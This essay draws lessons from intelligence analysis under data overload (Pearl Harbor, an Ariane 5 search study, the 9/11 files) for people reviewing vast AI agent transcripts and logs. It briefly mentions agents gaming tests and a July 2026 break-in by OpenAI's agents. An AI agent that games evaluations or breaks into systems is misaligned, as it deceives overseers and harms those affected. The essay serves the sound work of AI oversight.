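# Intelligence Analysis Under Data Overload as a Precedent for Investigating AI Agent Records

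## Intelligence files, agent records and the problem they share

Intelligence analysts turn information about the world into judgments that a government can act on. Informants, listening stations, satellites and newspapers supply far more material than analysts can read. More than once, an agency has held the items that pointed to an attack but nobody put them together. The best-known case is the attacks of 11 September 2001. This problem is usually called data overload, meaning that the few items that matter are available but too hard to find and assemble within a much larger body of data.

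The records of AI agents now raise the same difficulty. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser, and the software around it stores what it does at each step. One assignment can leave a record that would take a person months to read. Anyone who wants to know what a group of agents did, as a routine check or after an incident such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, has to search through text that no one has read.

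### From collection to warning

An agency's work begins with a question from someone who has a decision to make, such as a minister or a military commander, and the agency then collects information. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006), a report to the US Office of Naval Research, lists the main types of source. Human intelligence comes from field operatives, informants and observers. Signals intelligence comes from communications and other electronic emissions, imagery intelligence from photographs and from radar or infrared pictures, and open-source intelligence from anything public. A US military training center estimated in 1996 that open sources provided between 40 and 80 percent of the data that American agencies could use.

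Raw intelligence is seldom readable when it arrives. Linguists transcribe and translate intercepted calls, and imagery specialists mark what they recognise in photographs. Until they do, the agency has the item but cannot use it.

Selection then determines which items a person will look at, through search terms, distribution lists and report subject lines. The analyst interprets what remains, judging how far to trust each item, how much weight to give it, and what apparently unrelated items mean together. Some of the people under study are also trying to mislead.

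Warning is the branch of intelligence analysis meant to keep leaders from being surprised. Warning analysts assess what an adversary can do and how likely it is to do it, and their assessments must be detailed and early enough for someone to act on.

In practice these stages overlap. *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study* (Kang and Stasko, 2014) followed three teams of trainee analysts at Mercyhurst College, each working on a real client's question for ten weeks. The teams were still collecting material in the ninth week, and the observers often could not tell which stage a team was in.

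### The analyst's day and the analyst's product

Most analysts have an "account", an area of responsibility that may be as broad as the Chinese Communist Party or as narrow as the habits of one terrorist leader. *The Work of the Intelligence Analyst* (US National Academies, 2019) describes the daily routine. The analyst keeps a list of open questions about the account, runs standing searches, and filters the results, often by title or subject heading alone. This shortcut fails when the report's writer described its contents badly. The analyst then reads what is left, sometimes several times, and considers whether each item is new, conflicts with other reports, or makes some development more or less likely. The analyst files the item in a shared database or a private chronology, or just remembers it. Under time pressure, analysts skip some of these steps.

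An analyst's product can be as small as a corrected map coordinate, a phone call or a single slide. It can also be as substantial as an article for the President's Daily Brief, which passes through several layers of editors who may send the analyst back to consult more experts. The National Academies observe that getting something useful to the right people at the right time often matters more than getting an assessment completely right.

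Intelligence analysts rarely decide what to do. They report to someone else, who makes the decision without having read the underlying material. Analysts are also rarely the only people who see an incoming report, since hundreds of officials may receive it. An analyst can contribute by recognizing how one report relates to another. Many readers may dismiss a threat against an embassy, while one analyst remembers that its details match a report from weeks earlier about a group's change of tactics.

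### The sensemaking model

Sensemaking means searching for, selecting and arranging information until it supports an explanation that someone can act on. In 2005 Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, of the Palo Alto Research Center in California, published a model of how intelligence analysts do this. Software designers have relied on the model ever since. *VisPile* (2025), which uses AI language models to help analysts work through collections of documents, bases its design on it.

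The model has two loops. In the foraging loop the analyst looks for material, filters it, reads it and extracts the useful parts. In the sensemaking loop the analyst builds a mental model that fits the evidence, tests it and revises it. On its way to the finished report, the material passes through a series of stores, each smaller and more orderly than the one before. Middleton (2015) describes these stores in *Human Functions, Machine Tools, and the Role of the Analyst*. Search results go into a "shoebox", a term that recalls the shoeboxes in which some analysts kept index cards. Passages that bear directly on the question go into an evidence file. The analyst then arranges the evidence in a schema, such as a timeline, a map or a table of who knows whom, and uses it to develop hypotheses and a story to present.

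One of the ten military analysts Pirolli and two colleagues interviewed provides a small example. He had spent six months aboard an aircraft carrier, reading the raw message traffic about one country's armed forces. The traffic was his outside source, and the messages he judged relevant were his shoebox. Each day he coded the activity he saw by type, such as exercises or aggressive moves, and entered it in a database, which served as his evidence file. Totals by day, week and month gave him a schema. From this he formed the hypothesis, which his superiors did not share, that the country's military build-up had a different purpose from the one its leaders declared. He presented his work in a daily brief to the commander, a daily written report and, later, a longer argument for his own interpretation.

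Most of the effort went into the early steps. The analyst spent several hours a day sorting messages, a task he described as "Take 100 reports and find the five gems." If each report took three minutes to read, he would spend five hours reading all 100, only fifteen minutes of it on the five that mattered, and would not yet have begun to explain anything. He said that in a crisis the traffic would have swamped him completely.

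Analysts divide their time differently on longer assignments. Another analyst had six weeks to judge whether President Estrada of the Philippines would fall and whether there would be a coup. He did not know the country and spent the first week on background reading, including travel books. He then compiled biographies of about 125 people and repeatedly regrouped them by military unit, family, region and past plots to test five hypotheses. Much of his work was rearranging information he already had.

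Analysts move through the model in both directions. A surprising item can prompt a hypothesis, and a hypothesis can send the analyst back to search for something nobody had thought to look for. Starting from a hypothesis is risky because people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe and to discount the rest. Several of the interviewed analysts recognised this confirmation bias in their own work. An instructor at Mercyhurst told Kang and Stasko that the model in an analyst's head is "far more important than the data", and that analysts seldom write it down.

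An analyst can therefore miss an important item either by never reaching it or by reading it and failing to see that it matters. So Pirolli and his colleagues looked for ways to find more useful material per hour and to give analysts some protection against confirmation bias. A tool that helps analysts find more useful material does not necessarily protect them against the bias.

### Signal, noise and the arithmetic of searching

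In this field a signal is an item that points to what is really happening, and noise is everything that hides it or points elsewhere. Nothing on the page marks an item as one or the other. *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) illustrates this with a printout from an Ohio radio telescope that was searching for extraterrestrial transmissions. In August 1977 the astronomer Jerry Ehman picked out the characters 6EQUJ5 in a page of digits and letters and wrote "Wow!" in the margin. Each character stood for the strength of a radio signal in one channel, and U meant thirty times the normal variation, but a reader without Ehman's training would see only a jumble.

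Woods and colleagues argued that the hardest part of data overload is that nobody knows in advance which data will be informative, because the meaning of an item depends on its context. They argued that people overlook this problem when they treat overload as clutter, to be fixed by putting less on the screen, or as a shortage of time, to be fixed by having machines take over some of the steps. They also described a "data availability paradox", in which technology keeps widening access to data while the human ability to interpret it stays about the same.

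Four quantities measure how well a search performs. In the naval analyst's example, five of the hundred reports are important. A reader might flag ten reports, including four of those five.

- Recall is the share of all relevant items that the reader finds: 4 out of 5, or 80 percent.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are really relevant: 4 out of 10, or 40 percent.
- The base rate is how common the relevant items are in the whole body of records: 5 in 100, or 5 percent.
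- The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant items that the reader flags by mistake: 6 out of 95, or about 6.3 percent.

A single formula connects them:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula shows why larger collections are so much harder to search. If the five important reports are among 100,000 instead of 100, a reader with the same recall and false-alarm rate still finds four of them, but also flags about 6,300 irrelevant reports. Only about one flagged report in 1,600 is then important, because the base rate has fallen from 5 in 100 to 5 in 100,000.

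Precision is also easier to check than recall. An office can measure precision by reading the items its search flagged. Measuring recall also requires finding the relevant items the search missed, which means reading the unflagged items, or at least a fair sample of them. An office can therefore know quite well how many of its alarms are false but have very little idea of what it overlooked.

### What agents leave behind

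An agent transcript is the stored sequence of one agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. If a person tells an agent to repair a faulty program, the transcript starts with that instruction. It may then show the model's reasoning about where the fault could be, a command to open a file, the file's contents, a change to the code, a test, an error message and more reasoning. The reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers is called its chain of thought. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that the stored data usually include times, token counts and error codes as well. Agents also leave traces outside their transcripts, such as files, system logs and messages to one another. The term "agent records" covers both the transcripts and these other traces.

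Agent records grow quickly because agents can delegate. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined a single run in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to research and write a machine-learning paper. The lead agent called tools 554 times and sent out sub-agents, helpers that each take on a part of the work, 79 times. A human operator sent it 57 messages. Eight times, the software condensed the agent's earlier history into a summary to make room for more, so a reviewer also has to keep track of what the agent could still see. The run generated about 13 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, and 89 percent of them came from the sub-agents, so a reviewer who read only the lead agent's part would have missed most of the text.

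The 13 million tokens from one attempt at one task come to nearly ten million words, at the usual rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 81 working days to read them, and longer in practice, since much of the text is code and program output. Some evaluations produce billions of tokens, and agents that run side by side multiply the text without giving their overseers more time to read it. An action in one transcript may also make sense only beside a message in another. Overseers can't rely on the final score instead because, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, it hides the strategies an agent discarded, its recoveries from error and any attempt to game the test.

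### Putting questions to the records

Nobody can read every record, so overseers query them through a search tool or an AI system. The simplest method is to search for a word or an error code. A scanner checks every transcript for one defined thing, such as a refusal to carry out the task, often using a language model as the judge. Dubois and colleagues use the term "direct querying" for asking a model open questions about a transcript or a whole collection, such as what happened, why the agent failed, or when it left the expected path. An analysis agent, an AI agent that reads other agents' records and reports on them, can pursue such questions by itself over many steps.

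In Pirolli and Card's terms, a word search or a scanner helps with foraging. A model that answers an open question also supplies an explanation, so it takes part in the second loop, sensemaking, as well. The person who receives the answer is in much the same position as a policymaker at an intelligence briefing, relying on an account of material they have not read. The account may also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a model acting as judge can overstate its confidence and that it adds more text for someone to interpret.

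Intelligence analysts and people who investigate AI agent records both have to find a few important items among a mass of irrelevant ones, with too little time to read everything. But intelligence agencies worked from fragments that their adversaries were trying to hide, whereas the company that runs an agent can in principle keep a record of every step it takes and use AI to read it. How well more than half a century of intelligence experience predicts what people will miss in agent records depends largely on why the agencies failed. If their analysts could not read fast enough, AI readers may remove most of the problem. If the analysts had the crucial items but misjudged them, or never passed them to the person who needed them, faster reading will help much less.

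## Signals, noise and overloaded analysts, 1941 to 2001

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft surprised the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, although American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic cables for more than a year. Several official inquiries tried to settle who was to blame. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the nonprofit research organization RAND, used the same public record to work out what information each office had before the attack, including information that later turned out not to matter. According to The New York Sun's *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94, Defense Analyst*, she had finished the book five years earlier. The National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, barred publication until a review under President Kennedy found that she had used only public documents.

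Wohlstetter concluded that the pieces of the puzzle were spread across several government agencies and that nobody at the centre had put them together. Some were lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Bureaucracy delayed others, and secrecy rules kept still others from people who could have used them. Earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win. In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling called the underlying danger a "poverty of expectations", meaning that officials kept watching for a few threats they already knew.

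One of her examples concerns Japan's aircraft carriers. The US Navy's radio analysts in Hawaii could not read the Japanese navy's main code, so they followed ships by noting which call signs were transmitting, how often and from where. In November 1941 they lost track of the carriers. They had also lost track of them earlier that year, when Japan moved forces towards Indochina, and believed the carriers had stayed in home waters as a reserve. They assumed this was happening again. In fact six carriers were crossing the North Pacific under orders not to transmit.

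Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, returned to this silence with a probability model. They found that it carried considerable information and that the Americans misread it. Some invented numbers show how the analysts could make a reasonable guess and still miss the warning. Suppose they start with a 2 percent chance that the carriers have left for a distant attack, in which case the chance of silence is 95 percent. Carriers also fall silent for harmless reasons, say 10 percent of the time. Given silence, the chance of a distant attack is (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98), or about 16 percent. An analyst who reports that the carriers are probably at home is still more likely to be right than wrong. But the chance of an attack has grown eightfold, which may be enough to justify sending out patrol aircraft.

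Such a case is hard to judge fairly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been easier to foresee than it was. Important items now stand out in a file where they once looked like all the others. Wohlstetter tried to correct for this by describing the noise around the signals. The historian David Kahn disputed her account of the signals, arguing in 1991 that American files held no intelligence of an attack on Pearl Harbor and that the failure was one of collection. The lost carriers fit either reading, since the listeners had noticed the silence but had no information on where the ships had gone.

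### Betts and the cost of remedies

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that nobody can eliminate failures of this kind. He thought many sources of error were dilemmas with no solution, and that the usual remedies either take too much of leaders' time or create new problems while solving old ones. These remedies include worst-case analysis, devil's advocates, debates between rival advocates in front of the leader, merging agencies, rewarding or punishing analysts, and training people to reason better.

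Measures meant to prevent intelligence failures have drawbacks. An agency that always plans for the worst keeps its forces on alert, and people learn to ignore its warnings. Colleagues learn to discount an official devil's advocate, because disagreeing is the advocate's job. A merged agency shares files more easily but loses the second opinion that a rival office would have given. If a government punishes analysts for missing an attack, they will warn of everything. That raises recall but also raises the false-alarm rate, and when attacks are rare, nearly all the additional warnings are false.

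If analysts correctly warn of an attack and the attacker calls it off because surprise is lost, the warning may look like a mistake. Avi Shlaim made this point in a 1976 study of the Yom Kippur War, and Betts later took it up. An agency that judges its warnings by whether the attack happened will therefore count some of its successes as false alarms.

Betts placed most of the blame for major failures on leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. If he is right, a better search tool helps only in the minority of cases where analysts missed the relevant data. His argument is strongest against anyone who promises to eliminate failures, but it doesn't establish how often they must happen, and a remedy with real drawbacks can still be worth adopting. Still, later reforms have tended to follow the pattern he described, which a writer for E-International Relations compared to whack-a-mole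 because new weaknesses emerge after each round of changes.

### The racehorse handicappers

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, questioned whether collecting more information was the right remedy for a missed warning. The book drew working analysts' attention to psychological experiments. Jack Davis, a CIA colleague, explains in its introduction, reproduced in *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023), that Heuer wanted to help analysts compensate for the mind's limits when information is ambiguous and circumstances keep changing. Heuer also devised the analysis of competing hypotheses, a procedure for scoring evidence against rival explanations.

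The experiment that analysts remember best from the book is about horse racing. In the early 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic worked with eight experienced handicappers, people who predict race results from the horses' records. He showed them 88 facts that a record might contain, such as the weight a horse would carry or how often it had finished in the first three. Each handicapper chose the five facts he would most want to have, then the ten, the twenty and the forty. Slovic then gave them data on 40 past races, with the horses' identities removed. For every race, each handicapper ranked the likely top five horses four times, using his five, ten, twenty and then forty facts, and said how confident he was.

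Average accuracy was the same at every stage. As the handicappers received more information, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed level, but all eight grew steadily more confident. With five facts, their confidence roughly matched their results, but by the end they were clearly overconfident.

The experiment had only eight participants, too few to settle the general question, and its design favours the result to some extent. The handicappers first received the facts they considered most useful, so the later ones were less important by their own ranking. A report that corrects a key fact does improve a forecast, and Heuer did not conclude that new information is useless. The experiment concerns analysts who already have the main facts and keep adding detail, and their growing certainty is a poor guide to whether they are right.

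### Three diagnoses of data overload

By the 1990s analysts had access to far more text than they could read, and agencies were looking to software for help. Woods and colleagues, writing for the US Air Force in 1998, drew on years of research in nuclear control rooms, cockpits, operating theatres and space mission control, where operators had already used several rounds of such software. They used cases from those fields and from politics to argue that clutter and lack of time are only part of the problem.

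To reduce clutter, some guidelines for computer displays in the 1980s limited how much of the screen could be lit, and one gave 18 percent of the pixels as the best figure. But anything a designer removes will be relevant in some situation. Woods and colleagues cite a nuclear accident scenario that is difficult because operators can usually ignore the critical reading. They found the same problem in politics. Before 1997, reports about Laurent Kabila, an obscure opposition figure in Zaire, would have ranked as minor. Then he emerged as the leader of the rebellion, and his old ties to the leaders of Uganda and Rwanda helped to explain the war.

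Woods and colleagues accept that analysts experience a shortage of time. They object to handing the reading to machines because a machine also has to decide what matters. In the mid-1980s, engineers connected diagnostic programs to live sensor data, and the programs applied their full reasoning to every change and bogged down almost at once. Until then, people had been choosing the significant readings for them. Even a program that can sort items by importance gives its user one more thing to supervise, often at the busiest moment.

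The Zairean war also illustrates the diagnosis they favoured, that it is hard to tell which items matter. Many reports described a town falling to the rebels, but the significance depended on the town. The fall of Lubutu meant that the rebels were pursuing refugees from a rival ethnic group, the fall of Lubumbashi mattered because of minerals, and the fall of Kasindi showed that Ugandan forces had crossed the border. A filter that matched the words "town" and "fell" would treat all these reports alike.

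From this, Woods and colleagues drew a rule taken from the study of vision, "organization precedes selectivity". The psychologist Max Wertheimer remarked that when he looked out of his window he could in theory count 327 shades of brightness and colour, but he saw a house, trees and sky. The visual system groups the shades into objects before a person can choose which to attend to. A keyword search reverses this order, selecting individual documents before anyone has arranged the collection by event, place or theme. The reader does not see the remaining documents, and so cannot tell when a whole theme is missing. Woods and colleagues therefore wanted software to arrange a collection according to the structure of its subject and to offer several such views, so that a reader could focus on one part while still noticing changes in the others.

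They argued for this by analogy with other fields and were open about the argument's weak points. Engineers know how a power station works and can arrange its data accordingly, but knowledge about ethnic politics or military doctrine is much looser, and an arrangement built on the wrong model misleads. Analysts who follow the rule also still need good expectations. In 1941, an office that organised its reports around a Japanese move to the south would have been well organised but unprepared for the attack on Hawaii.

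### The Ariane 501 study

An analyst told the same research group that, on an ordinary assignment, a customer gave him 24 hours to say everything he knew about the command and control structures of a country that nobody at his agency had been following (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 2001, *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*). A keyword search in a single database returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated that he could scan 15,000 messages a day.

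That rate allows less than two seconds per message over an eight-hour day, enough to read a title and perhaps a date. Reading all the results properly, at the three minutes per report that the naval analyst in Pirolli's study took, would require 2,100 hours, or more than 260 working days. Even at the faster rate, he could cover only about 36 percent of the results and had to discard about 27,000 documents without looking at them. If the useful documents were spread evenly through the results, he would miss nearly two-thirds of them. He could do better only if his extra search terms, or the order of the list, brought useful documents to the front.

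To see what analysts do in this position, Patterson and colleagues gave ten of them a similar task. The analysts had to explain why the European rocket Ariane 5 failed on its first flight, number 501, on 4 June 1996, and what the immediate consequences were. They came from different divisions of one intelligence agency and had 7 to 30 years of experience. Several had related expertise, but none could answer fully beforehand. Each worked alone for three to four hours, thinking aloud while two researchers watched.

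The accident makes a good test because its cause was unusual. Most rocket failures are mechanical, but Ariane 5 failed because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4, a slower rocket. Ariane 5's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the software to store, which shut down the main guidance unit and its backup almost together. The rocket's computer treated their diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles, and the rocket broke up and destroyed itself within a minute of lift-off. It was carrying four scientific satellites called Cluster.

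The researchers gave each analyst about 2,000 press and trade reports from 1994 to 1999 and a simple tool for searching by keyword and browsing by date and title. About 60 percent of the reports dealt with the accident, 35 percent gave background, and 5 percent were irrelevant, such as articles about women named Ariane. Most real searches have a far smaller share of useful reports. The reports also contradicted one another, as they do in real searches, with times for the explosion ranging from 30 to 66 seconds after lift-off. The researchers judged nine documents to be the best. Most were detailed accounts from reliable publications, written after the official inquiry reported on 19 July 1996.

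Two analysts dropped out of the comparison. One had researched the loss of a different satellite. The other refused to continue without a working printer, because he always laid printed documents side by side to find discrepancies.

The remaining eight all typed in a few words, looked at the number of results and added more words or a date limit until the number seemed manageable. One first searched for the European Space Agency and got 725 documents, cut them to 419 by date, opened 28 and relied on three. Another began with 250 results, added the word "lost" to reach 42 and the word "rocket" to reach 29, and none of the nine best documents was among those 29. The eight analysts' final lists ranged from 22 to 419 documents, of which they opened between 4 and 29 and relied heavily on one to four.

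The analysts chose what to open by title and date, which were poor guides to quality. For example, "Ariane 5 Failure: Inquiry Board Findings" sounded promising but was a one-paragraph abstract. Some analysts said aloud that they ought to run another search but did not. They had a reason not to, since each new search erased their sorting, their window layout and the record of which documents they had already opened.

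Four analysts relied on at least one of the nine best documents, and four did not. The averages for the two groups were as follows.

| Average per analyst | Relied on the best documents | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 10.5 | 11 |
| Minutes spent | 78 | 32 |
| Documents in the final search | 204 | 107 |
| Documents opened | 22 | 7 |
| Best documents opened (of 9) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Accurate statements | 9 | 7.5 |
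| Inaccurate statements | 0 | 1.5 |
| Topics not mentioned (of 20) | 9 | 9.5 |

Two figures in the left-hand column come from the analysts' individual scores, because the averages Patterson and colleagues printed for accurate statements (11) and unmentioned topics (6.75) do not match those scores. The corrected figures change the comparison slightly. The slower analysts made fewer mistakes but left out almost as much as the quicker ones.

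Patterson and colleagues attributed the difference between the two groups to persistence, with some analysts working longer and opening more documents. They found little support for the nine other explanations they tested, including search skill, experience and prior knowledge of the accident. The two groups' searches had returned similar proportions of good documents.

This study of eight people shows that even experienced analysts, named by their managers as among the best in their divisions, can have a full explanation within reach and miss parts of it without knowing. It does not show how often this happens, or that spending longer would have made the quicker four more accurate. The researchers sorted the analysts into groups afterwards, by which documents they had used, and anyone who opens 22 documents is more likely to come across a good one than someone who opens seven. There are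 70 ways to split eight people into two groups of four, so a perfect separation in a given direction, such as the one for time spent, would come up by luck once in 70 tries, and the researchers ran several tests. *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload* (Patterson, Roth and Woods, 1999), the longer report on the same sessions, describes the statistics as suggestive, not confirmatory. Only three analysts made the six inaccurate statements counted in the scoring, and one of them made half. The fourth member of the quicker group spent 27 minutes, opened none of the best documents and was scored as making no inaccurate statements, although the longer report lists one error by this analyst, about the original date of the next launch.

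### Three sources of error

The more durable result is the account of how each error arose. The researchers had recorded every document opened and every remark made, so they could trace the errors to three sources.

Some errors came from ordinary assumptions that were wrong in this case. One analyst said in the briefing that insurance would cover the loss of the Cluster satellites, though this was not in any document the analyst had opened. Satellites are often insured, but these were unusual research craft on the first flight of a new rocket, and nobody had insured them. Another analyst relied on a news story from the day after the crash and blamed a mechanical steering fault, the typical cause of a launch failure. The same analyst had also opened an article that gave software as the cause, but it was mainly about the next launch, and the analyst missed the detail. The analyst found the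 mistake when the researchers asked for a more careful second attempt. During that attempt, the analyst read the article on the next launch for the third time and wondered whether it was new confirmation.

Other errors came from the documents themselves. According to a translated article, the guidance units had reset themselves in flight and taken the rocket's tilted position as their new reference, when in fact they had shut down. Two analysts read both this article and a correct one. One read the correct article last, while thinking about why testing had missed the fault, and never noticed the conflict. The other noticed it and chose the correct account, which was more recent, untranslated and from a better source. But this analyst also said the wrong version "sounds good" and overlooked a third document, already opened, that would have settled the matter.

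The Cluster programme itself is the clearest example of the last source, information that had once been right. On 5 June 1996, the day after the crash, the press quoted a project scientist who said that there was neither time nor money to build four more satellites and that the mission was dead. About a month later there was talk of rebuilding one satellite. Later reports mentioned one or perhaps all four, and in April 1997 it was announced that engineers would rebuild all four. One analyst opened seven documents, but only two touched on the subject, the 5 June story and a vaguer document from 5 July that seemed to agree with it. The analyst said in the briefing that the experiment was destroyed and that there was no money to pursue it further.

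This analyst had two separate reports that agreed, and checking one source against another is the usual protection against error in intelligence work, as in journalism. Patterson and colleagues concluded that this check would probably catch the wrong assumptions and the faulty reports. It does not catch outdated information, because two good sources from the same month can both go out of date. Few of the analysts looked for updates. One who did, to work out how far the accident had delayed the next launch, found an article saying that the launch was "initially" set for May 1997. That date was itself a revision, since the plan before the accident had been for 1996. Even one of the four analysts who relied on the best documents wrote in a separate briefing that the Cluster programme was over. The table above omits this error because the researchers scored only what people said aloud.

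The reports already contained explanations, and the analysts spent their effort deciding which reporter to believe, using the date, publication, translation and tone. The researchers had expected them to reason from observations to the hypothesis that best explained the swerve and the shutdown, but saw little of this. Judging reports takes expertise, but it also depends on the analyst opening the right ones.

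### How much a search misses

At the end of the session, the researchers asked the analysts how confident they were. The one who had written off the Cluster programme, and who made three of the six scored errors, was "very confident" because "everybody agrees". Others cited the quality of their sources or the number that matched. Nobody mentioned checking for later developments. The analysts generally stopped once they could answer every part of the question, though being able to do so did not show whether they had missed anything.

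David Blair and M. E. Maron reported in 1985 on a legal team searching a database of about 40,000 documents, some 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. The lawyers wanted at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to each request and kept searching until they believed they had them. Blair and Maron then sampled the documents the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge those too. On average, the searches had found about 20 percent of the relevant documents.

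About four in five of the documents the lawyers retrieved were relevant, so their precision was high, but they could not see their recall, the share of all relevant documents they had found. Someone who has 200 relevant documents and believes they are 75 percent of the total thinks about 67 are missing. If recall is 20 percent, 800 are missing. The lawyers missed documents partly because they searched for the wrong words. The case concerned an accident, but people on the defendant's side had written about an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty", and nobody thought to search for those terms. Gerard Salton, a pioneer of automatic text retrieval, disputed in 1986 what the result implied about searching full text by computer. Patterson and colleagues note his dissent and draw from the study the narrower point that people who search a large collection without seeing how their sample relates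 to the whole can badly misjudge what they have missed. All eight analysts in their own study missed some of the nine best documents, and the most successful opened five.

From this they derived three tests for any tool claimed to solve data overload. It should bring important items to analysts' attention even when they do not know to ask for them, help them keep track of conflicts and updates, and discourage them from stopping too early. Patterson, Woods and colleagues (2001), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst*, turned the tests into design ideas and animated mock-ups. One grouped synonyms so that a search could widen within a theme and narrow between themes. Others picked out documents likely to be good, or let an analyst cut passages from different reports and lay them side by side. The hardest idea, a tool for finding updates, needed software that could reliably recognise when a new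 report overturned an old one, which they hoped future advances in language processing would supply.

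## What the files held before 11 September 2001, and why nobody put it together

On 11 September 2001 nineteen members of al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's terrorist network, hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Two official investigations then searched the government's files for what it had known. In 2002 the Senate and House intelligence committees held a Joint Inquiry, whose staff reviewed almost 500,000 pages. The 9/11 Commission, with five Republican and five Democratic members, reviewed more than 2.5 million pages and reported in 2004.

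The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002) concluded that no item in the files gave the time, place and nature of the attacks, but that the agencies did hold clearly relevant information, especially when considered together. The best-documented example concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, two of the hijackers of the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had a copy of Mihdhar's passport twenty months before the attacks.

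Information like this can go unused for four reasons, all of which applied in the Mihdhar and Hazmi case. There may be so much material that nobody reads the relevant item. The person who could use it may not have access to it. Someone may read it without recognising what it means. Or nobody may be responsible for acting on it.

### From an intercept to Los Angeles

In early 1999 National Security Agency (NSA) analysts studied communications involving a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East that already had links to al-Qaeda. According to the Joint Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions*, the analysts learned Nawaf al-Hazmi's full name from these communications. They did not report the information to other agencies because they did not know the people involved and the content fell below the NSA's reporting threshold. That threshold could change daily and depended partly on how many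 intercepts were waiting. Another organisation sent the NSA its own report on the same or similar communications. The NSA did not pass that on either, and did not realise it had the report until 2002, during the inquiry.

Late in 1999 the same facility produced the first names "Khaled" and "Nawaf". This time the NSA told the CIA and the FBI, but its analysts did not connect this Nawaf with the one already in their files. CIA officers, who were trying to stop attacks on the millennium celebrations, saw that the two men had indirect links to the people behind the 1998 bombings of American embassies in East Africa. They followed Khaled to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, where a group of suspected al-Qaeda members met from 5 to 8 January 2000.

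The Joint Inquiry's *The Attacks of September 11, 2001*, the narrative part of its report, says that the CIA obtained a photocopy of the traveller's passport while he was on his way. It gave his full name, Khalid al-Mihdhar, and showed an American visa valid until April 2000. Officials confirmed this with the consulate that had issued the visa. Soon afterwards the CIA had evidence that his companion's surname was Hazmi. Nobody asked the NSA to search its database, which had contained Hazmi's full name for about a year. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, told the inquiry that the surname was the only new fact his agency could have added. But the same consulate's records showed that a Nawaf al-Hazmi had received an American visa a few days before Mihdhar did, so the surname could have led to Hazmi's visa.

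The obvious next step was to put both men on the State Department's watchlist, which officials check before they grant a visa or admit a traveller. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had reminded its staff of the procedure a month earlier. But the Center had no formal process for watchlisting, and some officers had not been trained to do it. George Tenet, who headed the CIA, testified that his officers had enough detail to watchlist Mihdhar but stayed focused on the surveillance.

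The CIA and the FBI disagreed about whether the FBI had heard of Mihdhar's visa. A CIA cable recorded that the CIA had passed on the passport information, but the FBI had no record of receiving it. A CIA officer posted to the FBI to improve communication wrote an email listing exactly what he had told two FBI agents about Mihdhar. The email did not mention the visa. The Joint Inquiry judged that the CIA had probably not told the FBI about it.

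Mihdhar and Hazmi flew from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok with a third man. CIA officers could not arrange surveillance there in time and lost them. Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles on 15 January.

### The March 2000 cable

In early March a CIA station abroad reported to headquarters that Hazmi had made this flight, in a cable marked "Action Required: None". The next day another station, which had received a copy, cabled that it had noted "with interest" that a member of the group had gone to the United States. Headquarters did not act on either message.

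Tenet testified that nobody read the first cable that March. He said that overworked staff had no time for cables marked as information only. A former head of the Counterterrorist Center gave a similar account. He estimated that his staff watchlisted about 150 people that month and said they did not get to this case because of "the press of lots of other work".

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, reached a different conclusion. It found that several people in the CIA's bin Laden unit had opened the cable. Unlike FBI agents, desk officers there did not have "cases" that they followed from beginning to end. When the trail went cold in Bangkok, the officer responsible moved on to other work, and by March was no longer assigned to follow up.

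Both accounts may be literally true, since a person can open a cable without reading it, but they point to different remedies. The CIA needed more readers if nobody had time to read the cable, but more readers might have changed nothing if several people opened it and each left it for someone else. The Commission's version also explains the reply from the second station, where someone did read the cable and saw why it was interesting, but had no responsibility for the man it described.

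### San Diego

By February 2000 Mihdhar and Hazmi were living in San Diego, where they used their real names to rent a flat and get driving licences. Mihdhar contacted the facility in the Middle East that the NSA was watching. The NSA had information about these communications and reported some of it, but did not work out that the "Khaled" in them was in the United States. The FBI established that from telephone records after the attacks. The NSA avoided targeting people inside the country, partly because it regarded that as the FBI's work. The two agencies had no plan to ensure that one of them covered calls between suspects in America and terrorist facilities abroad.

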